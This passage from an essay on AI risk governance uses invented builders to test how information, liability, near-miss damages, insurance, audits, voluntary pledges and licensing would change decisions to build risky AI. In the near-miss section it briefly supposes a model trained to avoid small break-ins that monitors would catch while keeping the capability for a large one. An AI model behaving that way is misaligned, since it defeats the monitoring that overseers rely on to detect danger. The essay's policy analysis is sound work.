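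The new recruits also need some power. If five worried people join a company whose founder makes every decision, they can influence its decisions only by persuading her. They might persuade a founder like Ann, but not one like Ben.

### When better information encourages builders

Accurate information can also encourage people to take a risk. Smokers in a survey that Viscusi reports put the chance that smoking would kill a smoker at 47%, although he gives a scientific range of 18% to 36%. They smoked anyway. He also calculates that smoking rates would rise by 8% if people put the risk of lung cancer at 5%, instead of the 42% they believed. (Some smokers may have given a high figure for smokers in general and expected to be luckier themselves.)

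Ben is like a smoker who overestimates the danger of smoking. If he learned that the risk of catastrophe was 5%, his expected gain would rise from 0.40G to 0.85G. He might work longer hours, invest more money or oppose a pause he would once have supported. If the risk turned out to be 4%, Cal would join him.

Even information that drives some builders out can leave the rest bolder on average. Take the invented company with 500 Anns, 300 Bens and 200 Cals, who joined because they thought AI would be built anyway. Suppose everyone learns that the true risk is 10%, and all the Anns resign because they hold themselves responsible for the whole venture. The Bens' share of the staff rises from 30% to 60%, and they are keener than before because they had feared a risk of 20%.

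## Remedies that change the stakes or move the decision

A law that made builders pay damages for a catastrophe might stop Ben where better information can't. Under the entry rule, damages increase a builder's loss, L, which lowers the acceptance threshold, t = G/(G + L).

Suppose builders must pay damages worth 5G if a catastrophe happens. Ann's loss rises from 19G to 24G, and her threshold falls from 5% to 4%. She puts the risk at 1%, so she still builds. Ben's loss rises from 2G to 7G, and his threshold falls from 33% to 12.5%. That is below his estimate of 20%, so he stops.

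The damages needed to stop a builder equal her expected gain divided by her risk estimate. For Ann that is 0.80G ÷ 1%, or 80G, and for Ben it is 0.40G ÷ 20%, or 2G. Stopping Ann takes forty times the damages because her expected gain is twice Ben's and her risk estimate is one-twentieth of his. Liability therefore has the least effect on the builder who most underestimates the risk.

Liability can strongly affect someone who thinks AI will be built anyway. Suppose Cal could found a company that would bring him a private benefit of 0.1G. He is certain that if he didn't, a rival with an equally dangerous AI would take his place. He would suffer the ordinary losses from a catastrophe either way, so they don't affect his choice. But he would owe damages only if his own company caused the catastrophe, so damages above 0.5G (0.1G ÷ the 20% chance of catastrophe) would deter him from founding it.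 If he took a salaried job instead, his employer would owe the damages, and liability would affect him only through the company's decisions.

### What a company can pay

After human extinction, nobody could sue and no company could pay damages. A builder who thinks half of all possible catastrophes would cause extinction expects to pay half as much in damages, so it takes damages of 4G to stop Ben and 160G to stop Ann. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

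Courts would still function after some of those disasters. An article in the magazine Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which would bankrupt any company. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes. Once damages exceed what it can pay, it has no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

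In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could survive a bill of about $20 billion, most of which he thinks insurers could cover. From their finances in mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, that many smaller start-ups couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage if their investors didn't panic. OpenAI has grown since then, and its valuation had reached $852 billion by March 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

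Trout concludes that inability to pay isn't the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He may be right about anyone like Ann. If success is worth $10 billion each to her and Ben, damages of just over $20 billion would stop him, but stopping her would take $800 billion. That is nearly everything OpenAI was worth in March, and a company that caused a catastrophe would lose most of its value.

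### Damages for near misses

Weil would make companies pay before the disaster. If an AI system caused a smaller harm linked to a much larger danger, a court would add punitive damages, beyond what the victims lost, to cover the larger harm that nobody could compensate if it happened. The victims of the smaller harm would still be alive to sue, and the company might still be able to pay.

The effect of penalizing near misses depends on how likely builders think one is. Suppose Ann gives one a 10% chance and Ben gives it 40%. A penalty above 8G (0.80G ÷ 10%) then stops Ann, and a penalty above 1G stops Ben. The penalty needed to stop Ann is a tenth of what it was when she paid only for a catastrophe.

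Weil concedes, in comments on an online forum, that the scheme would work poorly if near misses were rare, or if the people in charge expected them to be. Ann may well expect them to be rare, since she trusts her company's methods. If she puts the chance of a near miss at 1%, it still takes 80G to stop her.

Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the near misses without reducing the danger much. For instance, a company could train its model not to attempt small break-ins that monitors would catch, but leave it just as capable of a large one. He would therefore base the penalty mostly on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

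*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this difficulty and calls the resulting signal to companies oblique and noisy. It adds that using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout's own proposal, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would make developers liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would require them to insure against that liability. Courts would still have to decide what "easily" means. Ann and Cal could both study OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and disagree about how close it came to something worse.

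### Liability for optimists

Legal scholars have studied people like Ann in more ordinary settings. Parisi and Luppi (2009), in *Beyond Liability*, argue that optimists take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they know the accident statistics, because they think accidents are less likely to happen to them than to other people. Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, add a second bias, the blind spot, which keeps people from fully correcting the first. (A tortfeasor is someone who wrongfully harms another person.)

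The three hypothetical companies that chose different safety methods each estimate their own risk at 3% when it is actually 10%. Each therefore expects to pay less than a third of the damages it will pay on average.

The best liability rule may depend on whether injurers or victims are more optimistic. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm she causes, however careful she was, so how careful she is depends largely on her own beliefs about the risk. Under negligence, she pays only if she took too little care. *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree* finds that strict liability with damages greater than the harm is best when injurers are more optimistic than victims, and that negligence is best when they are more pessimistic.

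The right increase in damages depends on the builder. Ann puts the risk at a twentieth of Ben's figure, so a court would have to multiply her damages by 20 for her to expect to pay as much as Ben expects to. Applying that multiple to Ben would punish him for optimism he doesn't have. A court can't easily tell which of them is the optimist, and Ann would gain by claiming to share Ben's estimate.

Parisi and Luppi consider the opposite approach of exempting people from liability for errors caused by optimism. That could make sense where victims can protect themselves and would take more care if they couldn't expect compensation. It is of little use for AI, where bystanders can do almost nothing to avoid the harm.

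### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could partly replace Ann's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. The insurer sets the premium based on its own estimate, and the client pays it whether or not anything goes wrong.

Suppose the law requires builders to insure against damages of 5G. An insurer that puts the risk at 20% charges a premium of 1G. Ann expected to gain 0.80G and Ben 0.40G, so neither builds. An insurer that puts the risk at 10% charges 0.5G, which stops Ben but not Ann.

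Ann wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. By her own estimate the cover is worth about 0.05G, so a premium of 0.5G seems far too high to her. Trout reports that in several insurance markets, overconfident and less risk-averse people tend to go without cover, while anxious people buy it. Nobody knows whether companies behave the same way, but if they do, voluntary insurance would mostly attract the builders who need it least.

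Compulsory insurance can also backfire with Ben. Damages of 3G would stop him from building if he had to pay them himself, because he would expect to lose 0.6G. But if an insurer that puts the risk at 10% covers the damages for a premium of 0.3G, he builds. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Insurers limit it by inspecting clients, making them pay part of the damages or refusing to cover them.

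Sandroni and Squintani (2007), in *Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism*, examine who pays when the law makes insurance compulsory. In their model, some people are safe, some are risky and know it, and some are risky but believe they are safe. Insurers can't tell the last group from safe people, because both want the same policy.

In an invented example with 100 drivers, 50 have a 5% chance of an accident and the other 50 have a 20% chance, but 30 of the risky drivers think they are safe. An insurer that sells one policy to everyone who thinks they are safe must charge for an average risk of 10.6%. If everyone has to buy the same policy, the average rises to 12.5%, and the safe drivers pay more.

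Compulsory car insurance can benefit all drivers when they know their own risk. Without it, insurers limit the cover they sell to safe drivers so that risky drivers won't buy it. If enough drivers are overconfident, compulsory insurance no longer benefits everyone and leaves safe drivers worse off. Sandroni and Squintani find that training people to judge their own risk helps safe drivers without harming risky ones.

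Their model excludes liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, so it is not a reason to oppose requiring AI companies to carry such insurance. The public would benefit most from that requirement, and public safety could justify some unfairness between companies. But if insurers couldn't tell careful AI companies from careless ones, a careful company could subsidise a careless one and would get little reward for its care.

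Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurers can learn to tell them apart, and points to American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A company they jointly own insures only the institute's members, and its premiums partly depend on the inspections. He recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with the leading companies insuring each other against catastrophes.

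Before 1979, nuclear operators already had liability insurance from ordinary insurers, and a 1975 law made them share the cost of one another's worst accidents. Yet they began to police each other only after an accident that year. Trout replies that jointly owned insurers are better at policing than ordinary ones, and that AI companies don't have to wait for a disaster.

A jointly owned insurer would also be run by the companies it insures. Those companies have all passed the entry rule, so they may all underestimate the risk. No insurer has a financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim.

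According to Harvard College (2026), Weil now combines these ideas in a framework that includes strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The arithmetic supports his opponents, at least for builders like Ann, because no realistic damages would stop her unless an insurer or a court could make her pay well before the catastrophe.

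### Taking the decision from the builder

A regulator could instead decide whether anyone may build frontier AI. The builder's own risk estimate and threshold stop mattering only if the regulator uses its own for both. For example, a regulator that puts the risk at 20% and would accept 5% would refuse permission, whatever figures companies honestly report.

| Who supplies the numbers | Ann | Ben |
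|---|---|---|
| The company supplies both | 1% against 5%: builds | 20% against 33%: builds |
| The company estimates, the regulator sets the threshold | 1% against 5%: builds | 20% against 5%: stops |
| The regulator estimates, the company sets the threshold | 20% against 5%: stops | 20% against 33%: builds |
| The regulator supplies both | 20% against 5%: stops | 20% against 5%: stops |

Licensing is one way to apply the last row. Before building a system, the company has to show that the system would meet the outside standard, so the rule works even for disasters that would leave nobody to sue. Nuclear regulators can also revoke a licence, which Trout considers an important check on operators who ignore their peers.

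### What the current rules require

Most existing rules for frontier AI are closer to the first row. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is one of the strictest in America. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July, after similar laws in California and New York, and that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits.

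The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and followed its own framework. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

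But the company chooses the thresholds in its framework and assesses its own models against them. A company run by Ann and one run by Ben could both write honest frameworks, follow them exactly and pass the audit. The audit would catch a company that broke its promises, and the Act also requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and protects employees who report dangers. These measures could give outsiders better evidence about p, but they don't limit the risk anyone may take.

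From 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement to operate in Illinois. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the safety of its models, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and the law gives private citizens no new right to sue. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million in Europe, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a later violation.

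Unlike damages for a catastrophe, these fines punish a company for breaking a rule, whether or not AI kills anyone. Ann has no reason to discount them, since her chance of paying depends on whether the regulator catches her. A charge that every builder was certain to pay would stop Ben at 0.40G and Ann at 0.80G, a much smaller gap than the one between 2G and 80G. But if success is worth $10 billion to each of them, the European fine is 0.06G and the Illinois fine is 0.0003G. Fines that small can get a company to file its paperwork but won't stop it from building.

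Companies have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When Cal expects others to build, he reasons similarly that a pause that leaves a rival in front may not make the world safer. Anthropic still halted some of its riskier work in August, so a weaker promise doesn't rule out restraint. But a builder who sets her own limit can also change it, and she is most tempted to do so when keeping it means giving something up.

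Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Signing is voluntary and no court can enforce the accord. The accord might still reassure someone like Cal that rivals will take similar precautions, but he would have to trust them to keep their word.

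Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but answer to someone else, could see problems that a yearly auditor would miss. Dario Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having them and that Altman pledged to match that commitment. Their effect would depend on their powers. If they can only report what they find, their evidence might stop Ann but not Ben. If they can also block a training run or a release by applying a limit that the company didn't choose, they could stop both.

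### Whose threshold should count

A regulator who sets a limit on risk has to base it on someone's tolerance. In a hypothetical society of five people, the highest risks they would accept are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 33%. If the most cautious person has a veto, the limit is 0.1%. A majority would accept 2%, and the average is about 8%, mostly because of the person who would accept 33%. If anyone can build alone, the limit is effectively 33%.

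Majority rule is the most defensible of these rules, since a veto would block almost everything and an average lets one extreme answer outweigh four moderate ones. But it still exposes two of the five people to a risk they reject. It also doesn't settle who belongs to the society. If American voters accepted a 5% risk, they would also be accepting it for people in Kenya and Peru who had no vote.

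The public's threshold is largely unmeasured. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey, asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, how serious that would be, and whether progress should speed up, continue, slow down or stop indefinitely. As in the surveys of researchers, none of these questions measures a threshold. The German survey described earlier found that the public gave risk more weight than experts did, so the public may have lower thresholds, but the survey didn't measure them.

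A better survey would describe the benefits of AI, state a risk of catastrophe and ask whether people would allow the technology. Respondents would be randomly assigned to groups, each shown a different risk. If 60% of one group would allow it at a risk of 1% and 40% of another at 2%, the highest risk a majority would accept lies between 1% and 2%. The answers would depend heavily on how the survey described the benefits. Many people might say that no risk is acceptable, even though they impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive.

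The regulator also needs a risk estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites two estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at about 3%, while the philosopher Toby Ord has put it at about 10%. If the limit were 5%, a regulator using the first estimate would let companies build and one using the second would stop them, so the choice of estimate matters as much as the choice of limit.

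### Cost, error and displacement

Companies complain about the cost of outside checks. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups and small AI companies, calling the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His objection is weak against this law, because only companies with revenue above $500 million have to pay for audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a better objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A rule with outside thresholds would make this problem worse, since somebody would have to judge the danger itself as well as whether a company had followed its own plan.

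Delaying AI could do far more harm than auditing it. Suppose AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. A year's delay would then lead to about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among people now alive, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. That threshold is low enough to make a useful delay easy to justify, but a regulator could do great harm by delaying AI without making it safer.

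Regulators will also make mistakes. In the earlier log-odds example, with a true risk of 10%, leaving the decision to one equally fallible regulator instead of ten actors deciding separately would cut the chance of wrongly building from 92% to 23%. But if the true risk were 3%, that regulator would wrongly refuse about 30% of the time, whereas at least one of the ten actors would almost certainly go ahead. If the regulator averaged five independent estimates, its chance of wrongly allowing the build would fall to about 5%, and its chance of wrongly refusing to about 12%.

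Averaging risk estimates doesn't help if the regulator's staff share a bias. People who think AI is dangerous may be keener to work on regulating it, just as they are keener to work on AI safety. If the risk limit were 5% and an agency hired only people who put the risk above 20%, it would refuse every application, whatever the true risk. Officials would also have a personal reason for caution, because the public would blame them for approving a system that caused a disaster but might never know which cures they had delayed.

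Governments can also be biased in favour of the AI industry. Trout notes that administrations of both American parties increasingly treat it as critical to national security and the economy. Such a government may be reluctant to refuse a licence. It may also rescue a company after a disaster, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from damages.

If one country bans frontier AI, developers elsewhere may build it instead. Suppose a company would build an AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the government stops it, there is a probability q that a less careful foreign rival will build one with a 15% risk. The ban then leaves a risk of 15% × q, which is lower than 10% as long as q is below two-thirds. So the ban fails to reduce the risk only if a replacement is likely enough and dangerous enough. A ban might also buy time for research or a treaty, or it might give the lead to a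 country that will never sign one.

Displacement matters most to people like Cal. He would welcome a rule that bound his company and every rival, but he would resent one that bound only his company, because he thinks it would change who built the AI and might make the outcome worse.

The table shows these remedies applied to the three invented builders, assuming that the true risk is 20%, that Ann and Ben judge the whole venture by the entry rule, and that Cal joined because he thinks AI will be built anyway.

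| Remedy | Ann: low estimate | Ben: high threshold | Cal: "it will be built anyway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing evidence that the risk is 20% | stops | continues | continues, since he already knew |
| Damages after a catastrophe | stops only above 80G | stops above 2G | stays out if he would pay them himself; little effect on an employee |
| Damages for near misses | stops at a realistic sum only if she expects near misses | stops at a lower sum than Ann | as for damages after a catastrophe |
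| Compulsory insurance | stops if the insurer's estimate is high enough | stops if the premium is high enough, but cheap cover can bring him back | stays out if the premium exceeds his private benefit; little effect on an employee |
| Audit against the company's own framework | passes | passes | passes, and may trust audited rivals more |
| Voluntary promise to pause | sees no need to use it | pauses only if the risk passes 33% or waiting pays | drops it when a rival gets close |
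| Licence in one country, with an outside estimate and threshold | stops, or moves abroad | stops, or moves abroad | stops, but expects a foreign rival to take over |
| The same licence in every country | stops | stops | stops, and supports the rule |
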